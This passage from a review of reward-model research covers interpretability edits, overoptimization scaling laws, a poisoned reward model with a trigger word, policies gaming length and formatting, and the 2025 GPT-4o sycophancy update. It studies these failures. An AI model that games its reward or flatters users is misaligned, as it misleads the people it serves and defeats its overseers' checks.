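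The library's bias tests need similar caution, because they use one to three pairs each. They suggest that ArmoRM rewards confident wording and the Skywork model penalizes it, but both results come from the same two pairs. Nadaf also derived directions for six concepts from contrasting texts and added each one to the Skywork model's activations. The direction for confidence raised the score by 0.77 per unit and the one for hedging by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so both directions probably contain something else that the model rewards.

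### From layers to features

A single layer's output mixes many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that turns an activation into a long list of feature values, z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant

Each feature i has a fixed direction, dᵢ. Training adjusts the directions so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original while few features are active at once. At the last layer, a feature with value zᵢ adds zᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the score. For example, if a feature for numbered lists has a value of 3 and w · dᵢ is 0.2, it adds 0.6 points. This formula doesn't apply at earlier layers because later layers transform the result. There, researchers change a feature and run the rest of the network to see how the score changes.

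The features come without names. Researchers usually give a language model some texts that activate a feature and ask what they have in common.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt to use this method on learned rewards, with Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. The reward came from a script that added up sentiment values for the words in a response, so they examined the policy trained on that reward because there was no separate reward model. In a related experiment that used a sentiment classifier as the reward, 21 of the 50 features they sampled concerned opinions about films, compared with 13 in the base model. They used film reviews to find the features, which could have influenced the feature descriptions in both models.

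Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into a new reward model called SARM. They kept the first half of a Llama 3 model's layers, attached the encoder from an autoencoder they had trained on general text, and trained a head that computes the score as a weighted sum of the features. The features therefore account for the score exactly, with no error from reconstructing the model's activations. GPT-4o described one feature with a negative weight as harmful actions and advice, and one with a positive weight as calculations and programming.

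These names are not always convincing. A feature that GPT-4o described as ethical considerations was active on a warning about sending sensitive information by email, but also on a routine offer to answer further questions. Its positive weight could be rewarding polite endings as much as ethical content.

To test whether they could change one preference alone, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses. On RewardBench 2, scores for correct responses to safety prompts rose visibly, and the distribution of all other scores hardly moved. Some of this selectivity was guaranteed, because the change can't affect a response on which the feature is inactive. The comparison group also combined incorrect responses to safety prompts with responses on every other topic, so a rise in scores for the incorrect safety responses would have been hard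 to see.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 for a version with a random encoder of the same size and 71.8 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. A network can therefore judge responses well with half its layers, if it is trained to. This supports the cautious interpretation of Nadaf's 90 per cent figure. But SARM is a new model, so its features can't be used to tell what an ordinary reward model computes.

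### Removing features from an existing model

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited ordinary reward models without retraining them. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They then identified features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version, set the top ten to zero, and passed the rebuilt activations to the next layer.

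This raised average accuracy across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 by 7.3 points in RM-Bench's hard setting, where style favours the faulty response. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points in the easy setting and 1.0 in the normal one. The average gap between easy and hard shrank from about 42 points to 29. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to length, which RM-Bench also varies, because these features were not chosen to capture it.

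The table shows two of the six models, with other edits for comparison.

| Reward model | Edit | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Ten formatting features removed | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Average formatting difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
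| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Ten formatting features removed | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Features chosen on the Skywork model removed | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, the Skywork model's preference for style reversed and its judgement of content got worse. They conclude that a sparse autoencoder is necessary, but their comparison doesn't establish that, because they subtracted the same vector at several layers from every response, including those with no formatting. Fein and colleagues' linear correction removes only as much of a feature as each response contains, and it did little harm to overall accuracy.

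Most of the strongest formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. The search covered only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders came from the base Llama model and rebuilt the reward models' later activations poorly. Formatting may matter in later layers too. Even in the first ten, rebuilding the activations without removing anything changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, so part of any effect seen after removing a feature can come from the rebuilding.

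The same method worked on a second surface feature. Adding small marks of politeness to the worse responses lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent, and removing the corresponding features raised it to 66.0.

#### Repairing preferences that a small change has reversed

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines pairs that a reward model ranks correctly until someone makes a change that is supposed to preserve the meaning. It uses three kinds of change:

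- GPT-4o rewords the parts of each response that most affect its score, and repeats this until the ranking reverses.
- A warning goes at the end of the better response and a reassurance at the end of the worse one.
- A trigger word goes into the prompt, for a reward model whose training data someone had deliberately poisoned.

The researchers tried two repairs on four reward models. One suppresses the features that the change makes unusually active. The other leaves the model unchanged and adds to its score a learned correction calculated from all the features. The table gives the range of results across the models and two datasets.

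| Change | Rankings restored by suppressing features (%) | Rankings restored by learned correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 14.3 to 49.2 | 20.5 to 82.1 |
| Added phrases | 10.6 to 65.2 | 81.3 to 100 |
| Trigger word | 95.1 to 95.5 | 21.3 to 91.5 |

The model had judged every test pair correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. The percentages therefore measure how often these reversals were repaired and don't indicate how common they are.

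The learned correction did best overall, but it is weaker evidence than feature suppression about how the reward model works. It could succeed by detecting the added warning and restoring the lost points, whatever had caused the drop. Suppressing features changes the computation itself, so the results for the trigger word are good evidence that a small set of features caused the reversal. Rewording seems to act through many features at once. Suppression also lowered the Qwen-based Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83 per cent to between 58 and 60 per cent.

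Not every reversal is clearly a fault. A response that ends by warning that it may be harmful or misleading is arguably worse than the same response without the warning.

### Changing the training pairs

Researchers can also use internal measurements to decide which training pairs to change. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs and ran a sparse autoencoder on activations three-quarters of the way through the network. They identified the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. They used these features to score how much safer the chosen response in each pair looked than the rejected one, then altered some pairs and trained new models. The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench for the 3-billion-parameter model.

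| Change to the training pairs | Safety (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Flip the labels of 5%, chosen at random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Flip the 5% with the largest gaps in reward | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Flip the 5% with the highest safety scores | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Remove 4%, chosen at random | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Remove the 4% with the lowest safety scores | 96.5 | 90.9 |

Flipping the pairs with the highest safety scores reduced accuracy on safety by almost 20 points without reducing accuracy on chat. The features clearly identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, but testing whether the original model's score depends on those features would require editing them in that model. A plain text search for refusals might also have found many of the same pairs.

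#### Reducing the weight of style

*Patterning in Practice* works without named features. Wang and colleagues started from a trained Gemma 2 9B reward model and sampled many slightly altered copies of it, all close to the original weights and all still fitting the training data reasonably well. For each copy, they recorded the loss on individual training pairs and the loss in each RM-Bench setting. The effect of a training pair on a setting is then

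effect = −covariance(loss in the setting, loss on the pair − average training loss)

If the copies that fit a pair better tend to do worse in the hard setting, the effect is positive, meaning that giving the pair more weight should raise the hard loss. The team wanted a higher loss in the easy setting and a lower one in the normal and hard settings, and calculated the smallest set of weight changes that should produce this. They then trained a new model on the reweighted pairs. About 5 per cent of the pairs received negative weights, and the team swapped the labels on these.

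The table gives accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs.

| RM-Bench subset | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
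| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

The fall in accuracy in the easy setting was part of the target. Accuracy in the normal setting barely changed, so the gain on hard pairs did not come from a better grasp of content. Before the change, accuracy was 17 points higher than in the normal setting when style pointed to the better answer, and 28 points lower when it pointed to the worse one. After the change, it was 4.5 points higher and 12.5 points lower.

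For chat, easy and hard accuracy ended up almost equal, but both were more than 8 points below normal accuracy. Style differences apparently still changed individual rankings, though they did not consistently favour the more elaborate response. For code, the reweighting had almost no effect on the gap between easy and hard accuracy, so reliance on style was not a single general tendency that the training data could reduce everywhere.

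The worst side effect was on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced it to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 across all pairs, largely because the better response was longer. When these pairs were restored to full weight, easy accuracy on such prompts fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1. Hard pairs still showed an overall gain of 14.6 points.

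A more detailed target, with separate losses for each subset, also avoided most of this damage. It raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by only 5.6, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The measurements took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 AI chips. The resulting weights can be reused, at least within a model family. Weights from the simpler target raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

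### What internal evidence can decide

Evidence from inside the models is strongest for surface features. Sun and colleagues removed a few internal features that respond to Markdown, and the rankings changed as expected if formatting had been adding to the score. Judgements of same-style pairs barely changed, so this influence is separable from most of what the models use to judge content.

The case that reward models learn answer quality is much less developed. SARM's feature for calculations and programming seems to respond to a topic, not to whether the calculation is right. Supporting the claim with internal evidence would require finding a component that responds to inserted errors across several subjects and whose removal lowers accuracy on answer pairs matched for style. Safety features are the closest candidates so far, but a feature for refusals could produce many of the same results.

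SteerRM used autoencoders trained on the base Llama model to find formatting features that also worked in six reward models built on it, so the ability to recognize formatting almost certainly predates preference training. How much formatting affects the score varies between those models, as the damage to Tulu from Skywork's features shows. Preference training therefore seems to have determined at least part of the preference itself. These results don't show where the difference between "love" and "freedom" arises. Finding that out would require editing the features behind those words.

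None of these studies looked inside a reward model for future value or for the identity of its raters. Nikulkov's modified models may be the best place to start looking for future value, because their scores partway through a response already predict the final score. Researchers could give these models response openings containing a mistake that the policy usually corrects, find features that track the eventual result rather than the mistake, and remove them. If the model had been forecasting, its midpoint scores should then predict how responses end less accurately but reflect the quality of the text so far just as well.

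To test whether the reward model uses rater identity, researchers could extend the crossed design with two raters. They would look for features that distinguish one writer's prompts from the other's, then swap the values of those features while the model scores the same responses. If the scores depend on which rater the model infers, they should move towards the other rater's choices where the two disagree and stay about the same elsewhere.

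## Predicting what happens when a policy is optimized against the score

Editing the features inside a reward model can change how it ranks existing responses, but optimization is a harder test because it pushes a policy towards responses that score higher than almost any in the preference data. Each interpretation of what the score measures predicts a different kind of response. To check these predictions, researchers need a gold reward, a second measure that they treat as the truth. In overoptimization, the score keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

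### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to compute the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model.

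They expressed the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100. Two formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

The constant a sets the initial benefit and b sets how fast it erodes. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at a²/(4b) = 1, when d = a/(2b) = 2, or about 150 samples. At d = 4 the gain is back to zero. Halving b would double both the highest gain and the distance where it occurs. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so policies could be optimized against them for longer before the gain peaked. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

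Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the score instead. An explicit KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

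The reinforcement learning formula also fits policies trained directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested it on methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment was itself a reward model, built on the same GPT-3 family as the models being tested. If all of these models overvalued long answers, the gold reward would also have risen with length, and the experiment would not have revealed the problem.

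### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat optimization as choosing the best of many responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons, the data covers at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. The best of m normal draws is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A KL divergence of K limits the gain in a similar way, to √(2K) standard deviations. Together these give

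gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this ceiling. Data raises it slowly. With p = 1, squaring the number of comparisons raises it by only about 41 per cent.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then applied best-of-n, with up to 8,192 samples, to 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest gain, while a line in √M explained 80.3 per cent. A line in log M explained 99.0 per cent, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The results show that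 the benefit of data grows slowly, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. The team added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so adding more comparisons per prompt could have a different effect.

The theory agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the gain at first grows roughly in proportion to d. It explains why the gain has a ceiling, but not why it would decline. Its ideal reward model gives each response the average gold reward implied by the data, and optimizing that score cannot lower the gold reward on average. Any decline must therefore come from differences between a real network's score and that ideal.

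### If the score is quality plus error

The most favourable case is a score equal to quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality. Choosing high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that

gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, a 2-point rise in the score brings a 1-point rise in quality. The score overstates the gain, but quality never falls.

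The same holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal policy weights each answer by e^(score/β), which equals e^(quality/β) times e^(error/β). Because quality and error are independent, the second factor doesn't change the policy's average quality for a given β, but it moves the policy further from where it started.

This conclusion requires the errors to have thin tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose that one response in a million gets a score of 10,000 by mistake. A policy that gives such a response one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.006, and its other responses are no better than before. The paper proves that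 with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in quality.

Selection can fail in the same way. If a system keeps only responses that score above a threshold, and the score's error has a much heavier tail than quality, raising the threshold eventually returns the average quality of the kept responses to its starting level, because an extremely high score is then almost always due to an extreme error.

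Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for random text and for a chatbot's output mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one of the tests on Starling was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, as much as best-of-n with more than a million samples, and would raise its average score by about 0.02. Heavy tails don't seem to be a practical danger for these two models.

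If errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, quality should not decline, yet Gao and colleagues observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of quality and that the responses with the largest errors tended to be worse. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, answers might improve with length across the range in the training data but not beyond it.

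### Working through a preference for length

An invented example shows how a preference for length can make responses better and then worse as a policy is optimized against the score. Let q be the quality of the response's content and L the response's length, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The two are independent and normally distributed. The score is q + L, but the response's true worth is q − 0.5L², so very long and very short responses are both worse.

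1. The score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, because q and L each contribute a variance of 1.
2. Among responses with a score of s, q and L each average s/2, because they contribute equally. Each also has a variance of 1/2.
3. The average of L² is its squared mean plus its variance, s²/4 + 1/2. The average worth of these responses is therefore s/2 − 0.5(s²/4 + 1/2) = s/2 − s²/8 − 1/4.
4. The best of n responses has a score of √2 × z, where z is the highest of n standard normal draws. Substituting this for s gives an average worth of 0.707 × mean(z) − 0.25 × mean(z²) − 0.25.

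| n | Mean of z | Mean of z² | Average score | Average quality | Average cost of length | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.71 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.47 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.87 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.63 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.91 | −0.62 |

Ten samples give the best result. With a hundred, the content improves further, but the harm from the extra length outweighs the improvement. With a thousand, the chosen responses are worse than a random one. If length were harmless, a response's worth would equal its quality, which rises steadily at half the rate of the score.

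This would be hard to predict from ordinary responses. Before selection, the score has a correlation of 0.58 with true worth, and length has none because responses that are too long or too short are equally bad. The harm appears only when selection pushes length in one direction.

The ideal policy under a KL penalty shifts the averages of q and L to 1/β and leaves their variances unchanged. The distance d is also 1/β, so the gain in worth is d(1 − 0.5d). This has the same form, d(a − bd), that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, here with a = 1 and b = 0.5. The gain is largest when β is 1 and is zero when β is 0.5.

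### Removing one feature can strengthen another

One remedy is to subtract the reward for length. Suppose the score also rewards confidence, C, so that it equals q + L + C, with all three independent. The best of 100 responses then averages 2.51/√3 = 1.45 on each. Without the reward for length, it averages 2.51/√2 = 1.77 on both quality and confidence. Removing one fault from the score therefore strengthens selection for the remaining fault as well as for quality.

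In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a comparable shift in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, varying a per-token penalty across runs. The table compares runs with no penalty to runs with the strongest one, which took off 8 points for every 100 tokens. Each figure is an average over four runs.

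| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the policy's original levels, so the penalty must have caused the decline.

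How it did so is less clear. In reinforcement learning with a fixed β, penalizing length should not affect an independent feature, so the rise in confidence suggests that length and confidence are linked. Lamparth and colleagues argue that shorter answers leave less room for hedging, and this reward model penalized hedging heavily in Fein and colleagues' earlier tests. But the length penalty may also have removed useful working from the answers, which could lower accuracy without changing confidence. The experiment does not separate these effects.

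Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between length and sycophancy. In 14,375 replies to people who described a conflict in which they had been at fault, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. In the training runs, they found no significant change in sycophancy with a length penalty, although the correlation suggested that the penalty might increase it. A correlation between two features can therefore suggest a possible side effect, but it doesn't establish that the side effect will occur.

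#### Why tests on a fixed set of responses can miss this

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set, but different starting policies. The test results are identical, yet optimization has a different outcome in each case:

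- The correction succeeds without side effects.
- True reward rises, but so does another unwanted feature.
- Another unwanted feature changes and true reward does not improve.
- True reward falls although no other unwanted feature changes.

To distinguish them, researchers need responses from the policies trained before and after the correction, with measurements of both true reward and the other features. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published methods for correcting such preferences reported all of this.

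In a retest on a set of chat prompts, subtracting the typical score at each length reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. Within individual prompts, however, the correlation was negative afterward for the four newer models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. Only the correlation within prompts matters for best-of-n. Policies trained directly on preferences can have a similar problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

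### A score made only of surface features

If a score contained no information about quality, the true reward should not rise even at the start of optimization. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) tested such a score on legal questions with yes-or-no answers, training Qwen3-8B against it with reinforcement learning. In place of a learned reward model, the paper used a weighted sum of three standardized features: the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the answer (0.3).

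During training, the score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent because the policy had mostly stopped giving an answer that the test could read. The true reward showed little of this fall because it gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Wrong answers also fell, from 40 to 3.7 per cent of questions, so the average reward dropped only from 0.10 to about 0.03.

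The test setup may be partly responsible. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and responses could have at most 256 tokens. Average length grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so the limit probably cut off many responses before the last line. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish this truncation from a learned tendency to avoid answering. The trained policy got 66 per cent of the roughly 35 questions it answered right, but that is too few questions to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

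Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50 to 33 per cent within the first 45 of 476 training steps. This fits the prediction of no initial improvement, although the run used only one random seed. The run also can't establish how a learned reward model would behave, since a learned score usually contains some information about quality.

### When several reward models share an error

Some errors may come from the base model. Averaging several reward models then helps less if they share a base. Suppose that each of k reward models has an error with variance v, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their scores has an error variance of

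v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging reduces the second term but not the first. If quality also has a variance of v, half of the gain in a single model's score is real improvement. Averaging five models raises that share to 83 per cent if their errors are independent, but only to 63 per cent if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models would raise it to at most 67 per cent.

*Helping or Herding?* tested this with T5 language models. At each of three sizes, the researchers pretrained five copies that differed only in random seed, then turned each into five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run also gave inflated scores to one another's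 top-ranked responses, as the inheritance interpretation predicts.

The table shows how often best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts beat the starting policy's summaries. The reward models had 3 billion parameters, and a larger model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3 |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3 |
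| Average of five with different pretraining | 90.0 |

Each model's scores include an undetermined constant for every prompt. These constants cancel in a mean, but they can change which model's score is the median or the lowest. The researchers therefore added a small training penalty that kept the scores in each pair centred on zero.

Averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs did not remove every error they shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Training against preferences for summaries doubled the length of the summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and left them with fewer numbers. In each case, the averaged models all had the same tendency. The preference for lists may have come from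 the pretraining text, which was of the same kind for all five models, but the experiment did not test this.

The judge can share these errors. When the researchers replaced the T5 judge with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the same preferences, they found more cases where extra optimization made responses worse.

Using reward models from different developers should help, but perhaps by less each year. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes if they share a developer or an architecture, and also if they are more accurate. It studied language models in general, so the size of the effect for reward models is unknown. Measuring disagreement within the group cannot expose an error that every model makes, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out.

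### When forecasts of future value go out of date

A score that forecasts how a response will end can become outdated when the policy changes. In the earlier example, an opening led to a score of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the right forecast was 1. Suppose the reward model learned from an older policy with those odds. For that policy, the risky opening was worse than a safe one that always led to a response worth 2.

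Training then improves the policy until the risky opening succeeds three quarters of the time. The opening's value is now 3, but the old reward model still gives it a score of 1, so a system that picks openings by their scores keeps picking the safe one. This error should be largest for the kinds of problem where the policy has improved most. Developers who score only finished responses avoid the error.

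This error needs a different repair from a preference for surface features. If the reward model judges finished responses correctly, developers can re-estimate the value of each opening by having the new policy complete it many times and averaging the final scores, without collecting new human labels. This would not remove a preference for length. In Nikulkov's experiment, the frozen value function worked about as well as one that kept learning, so staleness did no obvious harm over that training run.

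New human comparisons can help with errors that appear as responses become unlike the training data. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model k times, each time moving the policy by d/k. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k, so four rounds add 1.39 × b × d. Retraining doesn't change a, which includes the loss from selecting on random error. The formula must fail for very large k, since it implies the gain could grow without limit.

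### Gains for most raters and losses for a minority

When raters disagree, optimization can raise the average while making responses worse for some of them. Suppose that responses differ in quality, q, and in some matter of taste, t, and that these are independent and follow standard normal distributions. For 70 per cent of raters, a response is worth q + 2t. For the other 30 per cent, it is worth q − 2t. If the score equals the average worth, it is

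0.7(q + 2t) + 0.3(q − 2t) = q + 0.8t

Real training on comparisons gives something closer to the Borda count, but this simpler score is enough to show the effect.

| n | Average worth to all raters | Worth to the 70% | Worth to the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 3.12 | −0.72 |
| 100 | 3.21 | 5.09 | −1.18 |

The minority loses even though content quality improves for everyone. In this example the score equals the average worth, so an experiment that used average worth as its gold reward would show no overoptimization. The loss would appear only if the two groups were plotted as separate curves.

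The minority loses only if taste has enough weight. With q + t and q − t in place of q + 2t and q − 2t, both groups gain, though the minority gains less. If taste has weight c, the minority loses when 0.4c² is greater than 1, which means when c is above about 1.6. Evidence that raters disagree is therefore not enough to predict that optimization will harm some of them.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update in 2025

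OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

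The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It also found that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

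Tests before the release gave little warning. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. The measures it uses in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so a policy that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well on them.

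The episode has more than one possible explanation. Agreement may have acted as a surface feature that raised the score whether or not the user was right. The reward may also have failed to predict later outcomes, since a thumbs-up is an immediate judgement, and immediate ratings rewarded false claims in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. An earlier company statement quoted in Willison (2025) supports this second explanation. The company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

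Differences between users may also have mattered. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, notes that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. But the company did not publish results for separate groups, so we can't tell whether some people benefited while others were worse off. It also did not publish a test of each change separately, which would be needed to establish how much the new reward signal contributed.

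### Predictions that still need a test

No published experiment appears to have tested whether forecasts of future value go out of date as described above. A researcher could freeze one of Nikulkov's modified reward models, train a policy for a long time, and have each saved version of the policy complete the same set of openings. If the scores are forecasts for the older policy, their errors should grow most where the policy's success rate has changed most.

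The prediction about groups of raters also seems to be untested for language models. To test it, researchers would need to collect labels from two groups on the same pairs, train a policy on the pooled labels, have both groups judge its responses at several stages of training, and plot a separate curve for each group. The groups would have to firmly disagree on some of the questions.

*Helping or Herding?* tested whether reward models with the same pretraining share errors, but not whether a policy picks up the inherited values that Christian and colleagues measured. Researchers could test this by training copies of one policy against Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that had learned from identical pairs. If the difference in values carries over, the copy trained against the Llama-based model should move towards answers about freedom and achievement, and the copy trained against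 the Gemma-based model towards answers about love and family. A third copy, trained against the average of the two scores, would show whether mixing base models cancels the difference.

Some of the general formulas also need wider tests. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and used labels from a gold reward model, so their formula has not been tested with human labels or with a policy that changes during training. Gao and colleagues derived the benefit of repeated retraining but did not run the experiment. The evidence on heavy tails comes from two reward models released by 2024, and Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny part of the possible text. A policy trained for longer, or against a newer reward model, might find extreme errors that their search missed.

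## Predicting how the score holds up on new prompts, responses and raters

Even when developers are not training a policy against a reward model, they reuse it on text unlike its training data, such as new subjects and languages or responses from newer language models, and for users who differ from the original raters. Without that training, there is no pressure toward responses that the model overrates, so how much accuracy the score loses depends on what it tracks and on what has changed.

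| If the score tracks | Rankings should stay accurate after | Rankings should get worse after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | Rewording, translation or reformatting | A move to subjects where the network can't tell good answers from bad |
| Future value | New prompts, if the same policy writes the rest | A change of policy, or longer tasks with more still to come |
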